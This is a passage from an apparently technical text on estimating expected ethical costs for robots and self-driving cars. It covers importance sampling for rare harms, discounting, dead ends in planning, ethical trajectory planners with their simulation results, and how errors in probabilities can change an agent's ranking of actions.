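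Suppose the engineers change the simulation so that the patient is injured in half of the runs. Each injury now has a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, so it adds 2 to the total instead of 100. Half the runs score 2 and half score 0. The mean is still 1, but the standard deviation has fallen from 9.95 to 1, so the engineers need 16 runs instead of about 1,600 to get a standard error of 0.25.

This small example uses the figure the engineers are trying to find, 0.01. In practice they change the frequency of causes whose probabilities they do know, such as a slippery floor or an error in the robot's steering, and use the simulator to find out whether an injury follows. Biondini illustrates the idea with coin tosses. The chance of at least 85 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin is about 2.4 in ten trillion, and none of Biondini's 100,000 ordinary simulations came close to 85. High counts are much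 more common with a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Each head has a weight of 0.5/0.7 and each tail 0.5/0.3, and the weight of a run is the product of all 100. A run with exactly 85 heads counts for less than a billionth of an ordinary run.

The same technique works for language models. Repeated sampling from a well-behaved model rarely produces a harmful answer, so *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) takes answers from a deliberately unsafe model and reweights them. The difficulty is building an unsafe model that produces the same harmful answers as the model under study.

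Biondini calls the choice of distribution the hardest part of importance sampling, and warns that a bad choice can make the estimate less accurate than one from ordinary sampling. The simulation must also give some probability to every way the harm could happen. If the engineers simulate collisions but never a patient who falls after being startled, reweighting cannot add those falls to the estimate.

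### Harms that can happen only once

Suppose a robot has a 0.01 chance of injuring a patient each day for 100 days. The expected number of injuries is 100 × 0.01 = 1, and if every injury costs 100, the expected total is 100. That sum is right even if the days are not independent, because expected values always add. But if the harm can happen only once, such as the death of a particular patient, the sum no longer gives its probability. With an independent risk each day, the probability over 100 days is:

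1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

Adding the daily risks would give 100%, and 200% over 200 days. In Lost Insulin, adding 6 for each of the two hours of waiting would give 12, which is more than the cost if Hal were certain to die. The Bellman equation avoids this by multiplying the second hour's cost by 0.4, the chance that Hal is still alive.

The 63% figure depends on each day carrying an independent 1% risk. If the 1% reflects a hidden defect that either harms the patient on the first day or never does, the risk over 100 days is still 1%.

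This problem also arises, at a much smaller scale, when a robot plans a route. Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015), in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, examine the usual shortcuts for estimating the chance that a robot hits something along a path. Planners calculate the risk at a series of points, then either add the risks or combine them as if they were independent. Both shortcuts count the same danger repeatedly, because a robot that has drifted towards a wall at one point is probably still close to it at the next. For one set of paths with a true collision risk of about 1%, adding gave an average estimate of 23% and assuming independence gave 20%. As planners check more points, the sum rises without limit and the other estimate approaches 100%, whatever the true risk.

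Adding the collision risks at separate points on a path can overstate the chance of a collision at those points but cannot understate it. The sum may still rank paths correctly, but a planner with a fixed safety limit could reject every path, including safe ones. Janson and colleagues instead simulate whole journeys, counting a run as one collision however many points it affects. With importance sampling and a related technique, they needed roughly 1,700 to 3,000 simulated journeys per estimate.

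### Costs that depend on the path

The Bellman equations also assume that the cost of a step depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Many moral costs depend on what happened earlier. Breaking a second promise to the same person may be worse than breaking the first. The cost of an injury also depends on how many people have already been injured, if the scale counts each further victim for less than the one before.

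Adding the relevant history to the state solves this problem. If the state includes the number of injuries so far, the cost of the next one is again fixed. *GUBS* (Freire and Delgado, 2017) does this in general form. Its state includes the accumulated cost C, and a step with cost c is scored as u(C + c) − u(C), where u is any function that values the total. When the agent adds up these scores, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving only the value of the final total, apart from a constant. This makes the problem larger, because every original state needs a separate entry for each possible total.

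### Discounting later harm

Many planning methods discount later costs, multiplying them by another factor of γ for each step of delay. Card and Smith include this discount factor in their version of consequentialism. The Bellman equation then has γJ*(s′,t+1) in place of J*(s′,t+1). At a factor of 0.99 per day, an injury with a cost of 100 counts as 37 if it happens in 100 days and less than 3 if it happens in a year. An agent that discounts this way would cause three such injuries 120 days from now, at a total discounted cost of 90, to avoid causing one today.

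A respectable reason for some discounting is that the process might end before a later harm can happen. If there is a 1% chance each day that it ends, for example because the hospital retires the robot, then a harm 100 days away has only a 37% chance of still being possible. But the transition model can represent that chance directly, and including it in both the model and γ would count it twice. Uncertainty about distant predictions is a weaker reason, because the true risk might be higher than predicted as well as lower. Neither reason implies that an injury is less bad for the patient because it happens later. If γ is used only to keep an endless sum finite, it should not determine the choice between harming one person now and harming three people later.

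### Goals that may be out of reach

Some tasks have no fixed last step and end only when the agent reaches a goal. Finding the policy that reaches the goal at the lowest expected cost is a *stochastic shortest path problem*. *Value iteration* can solve it by starting with a guess of the expected cost from each state and applying the Bellman equation repeatedly until the estimates stop changing. The method assumes that some policy is certain to reach the goal.

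Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, study what happens when this assumption fails. A *dead end* is a state from which the agent can never reach the goal, such as the bottom of a staircase for a robot on wheels. If every minute of delay has a cost, a robot stuck there forever accumulates infinite cost. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of getting stuck makes a policy's expected cost infinite. If every policy carries some such chance, they all have infinite expected cost, so expected cost can no longer rank them.

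One solution is to assign a finite cost D to failure, which Kolobov and colleagues compare to missing a concert in another city and losing the price of the ticket. In their numerical example, a risky action costs 1 and has an even chance of ending in failure, while a safe action costs 3 and always succeeds. With D = 4, the risky action has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, the same as the safe action. The safe action is better if D is above 4, and the risky one is better if D is between 2 and 4. If D is below 2, giving up immediately and incurring D has the lowest expected cost.

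A discount factor γ below 1 also keeps the total finite, but it determines how bad failure is, even if the designer picks it for convenience. If being stuck costs 1 per step, being stuck forever costs 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99 and 10 when it is 0.9.

For cases like climbing Mount Everest, where failure may mean death, Kolobov and colleagues propose maximizing the probability of success and using cost only to break ties. They prove that a large enough D gives the same policies. In their tests, D = 500 was always large enough, and solving the problem with that value was at least ten times faster.

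*Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) explains that when success is ranked first, the tie-breaking cost covers only the runs that reach the goal. This is a drawback for ethical costs, because injuries the robot causes during a failed delivery would not count. The paper describes an alternative that includes the cost of failed runs up to the point where success becomes impossible.

Freire and Delgado raise a different objection, that an agent that puts success first will accept any increase in cost for a tiny improvement in its chance of success. In their example, a person who wants to cross a river can swim, at some risk of being swept over a waterfall, or walk 10,000 metres to a bridge. Walking further upstream before swimming reduces the risk, but a person following this rule always goes to the bridge. They would also choose a 90% chance of success at a cost of 1,000 over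 an 89% chance at a cost of 1.

Their own model gives each outcome a utility that falls as cost rises but stays within a fixed range, say 0 to 1, and adds a bonus K for reaching the goal. If K is above 1, any success is better than any failure, but the agent can still accept a slightly lower chance of success to avoid a large cost. It can prefer the policy with the lower chance only if that chance divided by the higher one exceeds K/(K + 1). With K = 1, it can prefer another policy to one that is certain to succeed only if the other policy succeeds more than half the time. With K above 89, it always prefers a 90% chance to an 89% chance.

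This makes the trade-off explicit, but the fixed range suits walking distances better than injuries. In the experiments, the utility of a cost C is e^(−0.1C), which is 0.007 at a cost of 50 and 0.00005 at 100. An agent using that function for harm to people would treat the two costs as almost equal. A finite penalty for failure avoids this problem and is easier to explain, provided the designer can defend the size of the penalty.

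### How the computation grows

Backward calculation is efficient when the list of states is short. With 1,000 states, three actions, ten successor states for each action and 100 steps, it takes 1,000 × 3 × 10 × 100 = 3 million multiplications, which a computer can do almost instantly. Doubling the number of steps doubles the work. Following every path separately would mean 30 branches at each step, or more than 24 million paths after five steps. Backward calculation takes far less work because it merges all the paths that arrive in the same state at the same time.

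The number of states is usually the obstacle. A description with 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million possible states, and one with 30 has about a billion. Kolker and colleagues' expanded version of Lost Insulin has only 286 combinations of state and time, and their program solved it in less than a tenth of a second. They still recommend the program only for small problems, partly because it compares complete histories, and the number of histories can grow exponentially.

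*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) considers an agent that can combine actions into plans whose value is not the sum of the actions' values. Four actions allow 15 plans if order does not matter and 64 if it does. Ten actions allow 1,023 and nearly ten million. Hidden information makes planning harder. If the robot cannot tell whether a patient is unsteady, it has to plan for every belief it might form from what it observes. No known method solves all such problems in a reasonable time even when the horizon is fixed, and no algorithm can solve them all when it is unlimited.

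Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. The results support this for a machine that must find the best action in every possible situation, but they concern the hardest cases, and many ordinary ones are still easy to solve. They also do not rule out a good approximation for a particular hospital. A designer can leave out details, search only the states the robot is likely to reach, or shorten the horizon, but each shortcut can change the ranking. For example, when Hal's hourly risk of death is 0.4, cutting the horizon from two hours to one changes the best action from stealing to waiting.

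## Expected harm in automated driving

Software for a self-driving car has to rank possible movements without knowing where the people around the car will go. It compares a limited set of movements, predicts only a few seconds ahead and repeats the calculation as the car moves. *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles* (de Moura, Chatila and colleagues, 2020) describes an early design that treats driving as a Markov decision process (MDP). The state contains the car's position, direction, speed and steering angle, and an action combines an acceleration with a turn of the wheel. After an action, the car usually has a 0.8 probability of reaching the intended state and a 0.1 probability of reaching each of two neighbouring states.

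In ordinary traffic this car follows its route, obeys traffic rules and keeps its distance without any ethical calculation. Only when every available action would cause an accident does the software work out an expected harm for each road user k:

Expected harm to k = Σ P(s′|s,a) × h_k(s,a,s′)

Here h_k is the change in k's velocity in the collision, multiplied by a number for k's physical vulnerability. This is the one-step formula again, but it gives a separate total for each road user, so the car also needs a rule for combining the totals. The paper tries three:

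- Utilitarian: choose the action with the lowest sum.
- Contractarian, after the philosopher John Rawls: start from the action that spreads harm most evenly, then reduce the largest expected harm as long as nobody else's increases.
- Egalitarian: weight each road user's expected harm by a measure of how unequal the harms are, and choose the lowest weighted sum.

In the simulated test, two pedestrians are in the road and an oncoming car blocks the other lane. Each of the three rules selected a different action, and the car hit a pedestrian under all of them. The speed at impact was 3.1 metres per second under the utilitarian rule, 4 under the contractarian rule and 4.5 under the egalitarian rule. The egalitarian rule made the car speed up and selected an action that the software predicted would hit both pedestrians. At such low speeds, the fatality data did not distinguish pedestrians from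 drivers, so de Moura and colleagues gave everyone the same vulnerability, and the rules did not account for the pedestrians' lack of protection.

A bigger weakness is that the software considers harm only once a crash is unavoidable. A car that passes close to a cyclist puts the cyclist at risk even if they don't collide, and cars do this far more often than they have to choose whom to hit.

### From a predicted path to a risk

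Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, apply ethical costs to all driving. Their planner repeats four steps:

1. Generate many possible trajectories, each of which is a path with a speed at every moment, and calculate the risk that each one creates for each road user.
2. Sort the trajectories into four levels: physically impossible, certain to collide if others move as predicted, above a limit on risk, and valid.
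3. Take the best level that contains any trajectories, and calculate the cost of each trajectory in it.
4. Follow the cheapest trajectory for one time step, then start again.

Geisslinger's doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), describes the trajectories. They combine several sideways shifts with several target speeds, and each covers the next 2 seconds, or about 28 metres at 50 km/h. Planning further ahead took more computing time and brought no significant improvement in early tests.

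A neural network estimates each other road user's most likely position at each tenth of a second, with a two-dimensional bell curve around it, using that road user's recent positions, the positions of others nearby and a map. The probability that the automated vehicle collides with that road user at a given moment is roughly the share of the bell curve that lies where the two would overlap.

The planner then estimates how badly a collision would hurt each side. It first calculates the change in velocity for road user A in a collision with road user B:

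Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

The two parties have masses m_A and m_B and speeds v_A and v_B, and α is the angle between their directions of travel. The square root is their relative speed, and the fraction in front makes the lighter party's velocity change more. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian's velocity changes by 9.5 metres per second and the car's by 0.5.

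The harm H, on a scale from 0 to 1, comes from the change in velocity:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

This is a *logistic regression*, which fits an S-shaped curve to data about whether something happened. Geisslinger and colleagues estimated the coefficients c₀, c₁ and c_area from a US government database of crash reports. They fitted one curve for people inside vehicles and another for unprotected road users such as pedestrians and cyclists. The coefficient c_area depends on which part of a vehicle takes the impact.

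With the invented values c₀ = 4, c₁ = 0.3 and c_area = 0 for a pedestrian, the collision above has a harm of 0.24, and doubling the car's speed raises the harm to 0.85. The formula also gives a harm of 0.02 when the velocity does not change, which is physically wrong. Geisslinger acknowledges this flaw but does not expect it to matter, because two objects at a standstill do not collide.

H is the estimated probability that a collision causes an injury of at least grade 3 on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 (minor) to 6. Multiplying H by the probability of a collision gives the probability of a collision that causes a serious injury. This is the simplest kind of expected ethical cost, and it counts a broken thigh bone as much as a death.

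Geisslinger and colleagues say they deliberately avoid judging whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. But using a scale that treats all serious injuries alike is also a judgement, and one that many people would reject. The planner leaves out property damage and personal characteristics such as age and gender. It counts each vehicle as one road user because the automated car cannot detect how many people are inside.

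### Why the planner takes the highest risk over time

The probability of a collision changes from moment to moment, so each trajectory has a series of risks for each road user. The planner keeps only the highest:

Risk of a trajectory to a road user = maximum over time of (collision probability × harm)

Adding up the risks at each moment would count the same danger repeatedly, as Janson and colleagues found for robot paths. Taking only the highest risk avoids this but can leave out some of the danger. If the harm is the same at every moment, the true risk lies somewhere between the highest risk and the sum.

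This choice can change a ranking. Suppose one trajectory passes a cyclist once, with a risk of 0.010, and another passes the same cyclist twice, with an independent risk of 0.008 each time. The planner would rank the second trajectory as safer because 0.008 is lower than 0.010, although its combined risk is about 0.016. Such cases should be rare within 2 seconds, when most of the danger from one road user comes from a single encounter.

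### Four cost terms and a limit

The planner's ethical cost is a weighted combination of four terms. R_i is the risk to road user i, and H_i is the harm that i would suffer in a collision.

| Term | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Total risk | Sum of all R_i, divided by the number of road users |
| Equality | Average difference in risk between two road users |
| Greatest possible harm | Largest H_i, raised to a power of at least 1 |
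| Responsibility | Sum of r_i × R_i, which the planner subtracts |

Total risk is an expected cost, apart from the approximation over time. Dividing it by the number of road users doesn't change how this term ranks actions, but it keeps the term on the same scale in light and heavy traffic.

The equality term measures the gaps between different people's expected harms, so it is not itself an expected cost. The planner can reduce it by raising the risk to whoever is safest. The greatest-harm term is not an expected cost either, because it leaves out probability, as worst-case rules do. Raising the harm to a power makes this term smaller, so that it does not dominate the others.

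The responsibility term gives less weight to the risk of people who helped to create it. r_i runs from 0, for no responsibility, to just under 1. A road user can be held responsible for breaking a traffic rule, for driving a heavy vehicle that endangers others, or for having been in a better position to avoid the collision, like a driver who runs into the car in front. To detect rule-breaking, the planner works out the area that each person can reach physically and legally, and treats a person who collides with the car outside that area as responsible. Geisslinger and colleagues hope this will discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of self-driving cars in the knowledge that the cars will stop. But they admit that the software cannot tell a careless pedestrian from somebody running for their life, and they leave the size of r_i for each violation to later research.

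Subtracting a person's risk can also reward the planner for putting that person in more danger. In the 2022 formula, the total-risk and responsibility terms both have weight w, but only total risk is divided by the number of road users, n. Together, the two terms multiply the risk to person i by w × (1/n − r_i). With three road users and r_i = 0.5, the multiplier is −w/6, so the sum of these two terms falls as that person's risk rises. Geisslinger calls this a substantial danger in the dissertation and divides the responsibility term by n as well. The multiplier becomes w × (1 − r_i)/n, which is always positive.

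The planner also has a *maximum acceptable risk*. If any trajectories stay within this limit, the planner chooses only among those, adding costs for discomfort and slow progress to the ethical cost. For example, a car would stay behind a cyclist if overtaking exceeded the limit. If no trajectory stays within the limit, the planner leaves out the added costs and picks the trajectory with the lowest ethical cost. Geisslinger and colleagues do not propose a value for the limit or final weights for the terms, because they think society should decide both.

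### When total risk and equality disagree

In a two-person case from Geisslinger's dissertation, the ranking of two trajectories depends on the weights. On trajectory A, person 1 has a 50% chance of the greatest possible harm and person 2 is safe. On trajectory B, each person has a 50% chance of a harm of 0.6.

| Trajectory | Risk to person 1 | Risk to person 2 | Total-risk term | Equality term |
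|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.30 | 0 |

A is better on the total-risk term by 0.05, and B is better on the equality term by 0.5. If the planner used only these two terms, it would choose B whenever the weight on equality was more than a tenth of the weight on total risk. B is also better on the greatest-harm term, since its worst harm is 0.6 and A's is 1.0.

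The equality term gives absurd results on its own. In another of the dissertation's cases, one trajectory is certain to cause both people the greatest possible harm. The other trajectory gives one person a 10% chance of a harm of 0.1 and leaves the second person safe. The equality term favours the first trajectory because both people face the same risk.

To find weights, Geisslinger asked volunteers in an online survey to make nine two-person choices like these. Among the 247 people whose answers counted, the average weight was 53.5% for total risk, 34.7% for the greatest possible harm and 11.7% for equality. With those weights, the planner would choose B in the case above. Some weighting of the three terms could reproduce all nine answers from about 81% of participants, compared with about 7% of random sets of answers. This suggests that the terms capture much of how people judge such cases.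 The survey doesn't establish what society wants, because most participants were men in their twenties and most were from Germany.

### What happened in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner, with equal weights, in 2,000 simulated scenarios from the public CommonRoad collection. They compared it with a selfish planner that minimized only the risk to its own car and a standard planner that ignored risk. Most risks were close to zero, so they looked at the 100 highest for each group of road users. The standard planner created more risk for everyone. The ethical and selfish planners exposed their own car to similar risks, but the ethical planner created much less risk for others, especially pedestrians and cyclists.

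The harm in the simulated crashes supported this less clearly. Other road users as a whole suffered about the same harm under the ethical and selfish planners. The paper attributes the mismatch to errors in the risk model and to the small number of accidents.

Geisslinger repeated the comparison with the survey weights, and also tested three of the terms separately. The figures are the total harm from all crashes in the 2,000 scenarios:

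| Planner | Own car | Pedestrians and cyclists | Other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Ethical (three terms) | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Greatest harm only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical planner reduced harm to pedestrians and cyclists by 1.91, or more than half. It increased harm to its own car by 0.51 and to other vehicles by 1.07. It protected the most vulnerable people, but the occupants of other vehicles bore about two-thirds of the added harm without having consented to it.

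The total for the ethical planner is only 2% below that of the selfish one, a difference that a few crashes could reverse. Larger differences are more informative. Using only the greatest-harm term was almost as harmful as ignoring risk, and it did badly even for the group that a severe collision would harm most. A planner that minimizes only the harm from the worst possible crash can choose a path with a higher chance of less severe ones. Using only equality protected pedestrians and cyclists best, but it led to much more harm to the planner's own car.

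None of these tests covered responsibility. The simulated road users follow fixed paths and do not react to the car, so only the car can avoid a collision. A vehicle behind may slowly run into it, which a real driver would rarely do. Many scenarios are also difficult by design. In a 2023 competition that used the same collection, the winning planners solved only 36% of the scenarios in one phase and 50% in the other. Researchers can use the results to compare planners, but not to predict injuries on real roads.

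*Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (Wei and Wang, 2023) modified the planner by adding a cost for trajectories with a high combined risk and changing the neural network that predicts movements. Over 2,000 CommonRoad scenarios, total harm fell from 22.35 to 18.16, but harm to vulnerable road users rose from 3.11 to 3.45. Wei and Wang suggest that the new cost may put too much weight on overall harm. Because they changed the costs and the predictions together, it is unclear which change caused these results.

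### Criticism of the combined principles

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticized the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, summarize Kirchmair and Paulo's objection as being that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

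The principles can conflict, as trajectories A and B show. Geisslinger and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply, but the dissertation treats such conflicts as a reason to combine the principles, since each one gives unacceptable results when used alone. This is reasonable, because any method that considers more than one thing will face conflicts, and weights are a way to settle them. But most of the moral judgment then lies in choosing the weights, and setting them equally or by averaging survey responses does not explain why a given amount of inequality should outweigh a given amount of risk.

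The point about context is harder to answer. Rawls proposed his principle of favouring the worst-off for the basic institutions of a society, which shape people's prospects over a whole life. The planner applies it to a single manoeuvre and to the worst injury that might result, however unlikely. De Moura and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty in their own work, noting that most ethical theories were made for persons or states and need to be adapted before a car can use them. The greatest-harm term performed poorly in simulation, which suggests that adapting Rawls's principle lost something important.

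### Risk from each road user's viewpoint

Tolksdorf and colleagues object that the planner estimates risk only from the car's viewpoint. They argue that two road users can face different risks from the same encounter because a crash may injure one more than the other, and because one may be less able to predict what the other will do. They say that the planner accounts for neither difference. It does account for the difference in injuries, since its harm formula gives a pedestrian and a car separate values, but they are right that it ignores the difference in prediction. When a self-driving car overtakes through another driver's blind spot, for example, the planner has the car's intended path, but the other driver may not know that the car is there.

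Their planner therefore calculates two risks for each encounter, both defined as the expected severity of a collision. The risk from the car's viewpoint depends on how uncertain the car is about the other road user's movement. The risk from the other road user's viewpoint depends on how uncertain that person is about the car's movement, which the car has to estimate. The planner can minimize any of three scores, along with a cost for leaving its route or intended speed:

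- Egoistic: the average risk from the car's viewpoint.
- Altruistic: the average risk from the others' viewpoints.
- Collective: halfway between the egoistic and altruistic scores.

The tests covered 683 CommonRoad scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 with merging traffic and 65 from recordings of a US highway. The choice of score changed how the car drove. In one T-junction scenario, the egoistic car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the collective and altruistic cars waited for it to pass. In a merging scenario, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap when others could predict its movements well. When they could not, it slowed down and merged into a larger gap.

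The collective car lowered each other road user's risk score by 8.4% to 22.3% compared with the egoistic car, but raised its own by 7.5% to 8.7%. The altruistic car had the worst combined score, because it put itself in much more danger without consistently making others much safer. Tolksdorf and colleagues compare the collective car's behaviour to that of human drivers, citing Krügel and Uhl, whose participants were willing to take risks themselves to benefit other road users.

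The percentages describe changes in a risk score that the planner adds up over time, so they do not mean that up to 22.3% fewer people would be hurt. Subtracting one percentage from the other would also be misleading, because the 8.7% and 22.3% are shares of different starting amounts. A car that minimizes the collective score should do well when researchers judge it by that score. The more useful finding is that the egoistic car's low risk to itself came with a noticeably higher estimated risk to others.

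The range from 8.4% to 22.3% depends on how uncertain the other road users are about the car. Tolksdorf and colleagues set that uncertainty by hand because models that predict how a car looks to others are still at an early stage. They took a prediction of the car's movement and multiplied its spread by a factor below 1 for low uncertainty, equal to 1 for moderate uncertainty and above 1 for high uncertainty. Everyone in a scenario had the same factor, so a driver with a clear view was assumed to be as uncertain as one who had the car in a blind spot.

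In these simulations, as in the earlier tests, the other road users followed fixed paths and could not react, so surprise could raise the estimated risk but never cause a crash. On a real road, a surprised driver might brake or swerve, which is one of the main reasons another person's uncertainty matters.

Both planners also depend on the same neural network to predict movement. Tolksdorf and colleagues noticed that its predictions were often physically impossible and too confident, especially about the first moments ahead. They replaced any prediction that required an impossible acceleration with a simpler one that assumed constant speed and a constant rate of turning. An overconfident prediction concentrates the bell curve around one path and assigns too little probability to the others. The car may then choose a trajectory with a calculated risk close to zero, even though it could hit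 a cyclist who swerves.

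## When an error in the probabilities changes the ranking

Whether an overconfident prediction changes a car's choice depends on how close the alternatives are. In the corridor example, the robot passes the patient because the engineers put the probability of an injury at 0.01. The costs of DETOUR and WAIT do not depend on that figure, but the expected cost of PASS is 100 times the probability of injury:

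| True probability of injury | PASS | DETOUR | WAIT | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | PASS, DETOUR, WAIT |
| 0.010 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 | PASS, DETOUR, WAIT |
| 0.015 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | PASS and DETOUR tie |
| 0.016 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.8 | DETOUR, PASS, WAIT |
| 0.018 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.8 | DETOUR, then PASS and WAIT tie |
| 0.020 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 | DETOUR, WAIT, PASS |

The *break-even probability* is the probability of a bad outcome at which two actions have equal expected cost. If the risky action costs L when the harm happens and 0 otherwise, and the safe action has an expected cost of c, the break-even probability is c/L. PASS breaks even with DETOUR at 1.5/100 = 0.015 and with WAIT at 1.8/100 = 0.018. An error of half a percentage point is enough to move PASS out of first place.

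### The margin condition

The same reasoning works for any two actions, including actions with many possible results. Write Ĵ(A) for the expected cost of action A according to the agent's transition model and J(A) for its true expected cost. The error is e(A) = Ĵ(A) − J(A). Suppose the model ranks A ahead of B with a margin of m = Ĵ(B) − Ĵ(A). The true difference is then:

J(B) − J(A) = m + e(A) − e(B)

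The errors do the most damage when the model makes A look too cheap and B too expensive. Even then, they reduce the difference by no more than |e(A)| + |e(B)|. So the two actions keep their order if:

|e(A)| + |e(B)| < m

Farahmand, in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, uses this condition to study agents that learn by trial and error and choose between two actions. Kolomeytsev (2026), in *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning*, proves a version for any number of actions. If no action's score is wrong by more than L, the errors can change the chosen action only where the gap between the best action and the runner-up is at most 2L. In the corridor, PASS's expected cost is 0.5 lower than the runner-up's, so PASS stays first as long as every expected cost is off by less than 0.25.

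To use the condition, an agent needs to know how far an error in the probabilities can move an expected cost. The *total variation distance* between two probability distributions P and P̂ measures the size of the error:

TV(P, P̂) = ½ Σ |P(s′) − P̂(s′)|

The total variation distance is the amount of probability that would have to move between outcomes to turn one distribution into the other. The sum without the ½ is the *L1 distance*. If the true probability of injury is 0.015 instead of 0.01, the probability of no injury is 0.985 instead of 0.99, so the L1 distance is 0.01 and the total variation distance is 0.005.

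Moving a small amount of probability from one outcome to another changes the expected cost by that amount times the difference between the two costs. No two outcomes differ by more than the range from the lowest cost to the highest, so:

|e(A)| ≤ (highest cost − lowest cost) × TV(P, P̂)

For PASS, the range is 100 and the limit is 100 × 0.005 = 0.5, which equals the margin over DETOUR. The limit is exact here because PASS has only two outcomes. With more outcomes, it can be much too high, since probability may move between outcomes that are almost equally bad.

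### Why rare, severe outcomes make a ranking fragile

Dividing the margin by the cost range gives the smallest amount of misplaced probability that could produce a tie, if only one action's probabilities are wrong:

| Comparison | Whose probabilities are wrong | Margin | Cost range | Misplaced probability needed for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASS and DETOUR | PASS | 0.5 | 100 | 0.005 |
| PASS and DETOUR | DETOUR | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
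| Drug A and drug B | Drug B | 490 | 1,000 | 0.49 |

The engineers could be completely wrong about which detour is more likely without changing the robot's first choice, because DETOUR would only tie with PASS even if the short detour were certain. Their estimate of the probability of injury has to be a hundred times more accurate. When an outcome is severe, the ranking can still stay the same despite a large error in its probability if the margin between the actions is also large. In Jackson's drug case, Jill should avoid drug B unless her estimate of a 50% chance of death is too high by at least 49 percentage points.

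The problem is worse when the harm is rare, because rare events are hard to measure. Suppose the possible injury were a thousand times as bad, with a cost of 100,000, and a thousand times less likely, with a probability of 1 in 100,000. The expected cost of PASS would still be 1.0, and PASS would still lose first place if the true probability were more than 50% above the estimate. But the engineers would now have to distinguish 10 in a million from 15 in a million. Reducing the standard error of the expected cost to 0.25 would take about 1.6 million ordinary simulation runs instead of 1,600.

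Leaving an outcome off the list has the same effect as giving it too low a probability. If a pass has a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing the patient, and a death has a cost of 1,000, omitting the death lowers the calculated cost of PASS by 0.5, which is again the whole margin. The error would not be apparent from the model's own cost range of 100.

### What 300 trials can settle

Suppose the engineers run 300 trials of PASS and record three injuries. Their estimate is 3/300 = 0.01, the figure in the example. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.002 to 0.029. If the true probability were at the lower end, only 2.5% of 300-trial tests would produce three or more injuries, and if it were at the upper end, only 2.5% would produce three or fewer.

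Both break-even points are inside this interval, so we can't tell from the data whether PASS ranks first, second or last. About 34% of such tests would still produce three injuries or fewer if the true probability were 0.015, and about 21% would if it were 0.018.

The possible mistakes are also about equally serious. If the true probability is 0.029, PASS has an expected ethical cost 1.4 higher than DETOUR, but if it is 0.002, the expected ethical cost of DETOUR is higher by 1.3. The trials have not narrowed the plausible models to one, so the agent needs some rule for choosing an action under a set of them.

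More trials would narrow the interval. If injuries continued at the same rate, 2,500 trials would produce 25 injuries and an interval of about 0.0065 to 0.0147, which ends just below the first break-even point. But nobody should run that test on frail patients, because it would injure 25 of them to settle a ranking with a margin of 0.5.

A test with no injuries can also mislead. If the true probability of injury is 0.01, the chance of 300 trials without an injury is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. After such a result, the two-sided 95% confidence interval for the probability of injury runs from 0 to about 0.012, which still includes 0.01.

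This result would be enough to rank PASS first with the costs in the example, since 0.012 is below the break-even probability of 0.015. It would not be enough if an injury had a cost of 200, because the break-even probability would then be 0.0075. Whether the same data are enough to determine the ranking therefore depends on the ethical costs.

These intervals cover only random variation in the sample, and they assume that the trials resemble the robot's real work. The data must also cover both actions. Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, give the example of a shop that sells out every time it places its usual order. The shop learns that customers bought everything in stock but not whether they would have bought more. Likewise, a robot that always takes the detour keeps collecting data about detours but none about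 passing patients. Parikh and colleagues prove that detecting a change in an untried action requires risking a loss, because each trial incurs one if nothing has changed and the action really is worse.

Estimating a whole distribution also takes more data than estimating one probability. *Markov Decision Processes II*, a set of lecture notes, gives a standard upper bound on the L1 error that grows with the square root of the number of possible successor states and shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. Keeping the same bound with 100 times as many successor states therefore takes about 100 times as many samples.

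But the agent may not need the whole distribution. *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model* (Jiang, 2018) measures a model's error by how much it changes the expected value of what follows, rather than by how much it changes each probability. For a single fixed set of values, the number of samples needed to estimate that expected value does not depend on the number of states. If a robot could end up in any of 1,000 positions after a pass, 300 trials could not give a useful probability for each one, but they could give a rough average cost if they included the rare positions that matter most.

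### Errors that cancel

The margin condition is sufficient but not necessary. It adds the sizes of the two errors, as if they always had opposite signs, but the true difference depends on e(A) − e(B), which is zero when the errors are equal.

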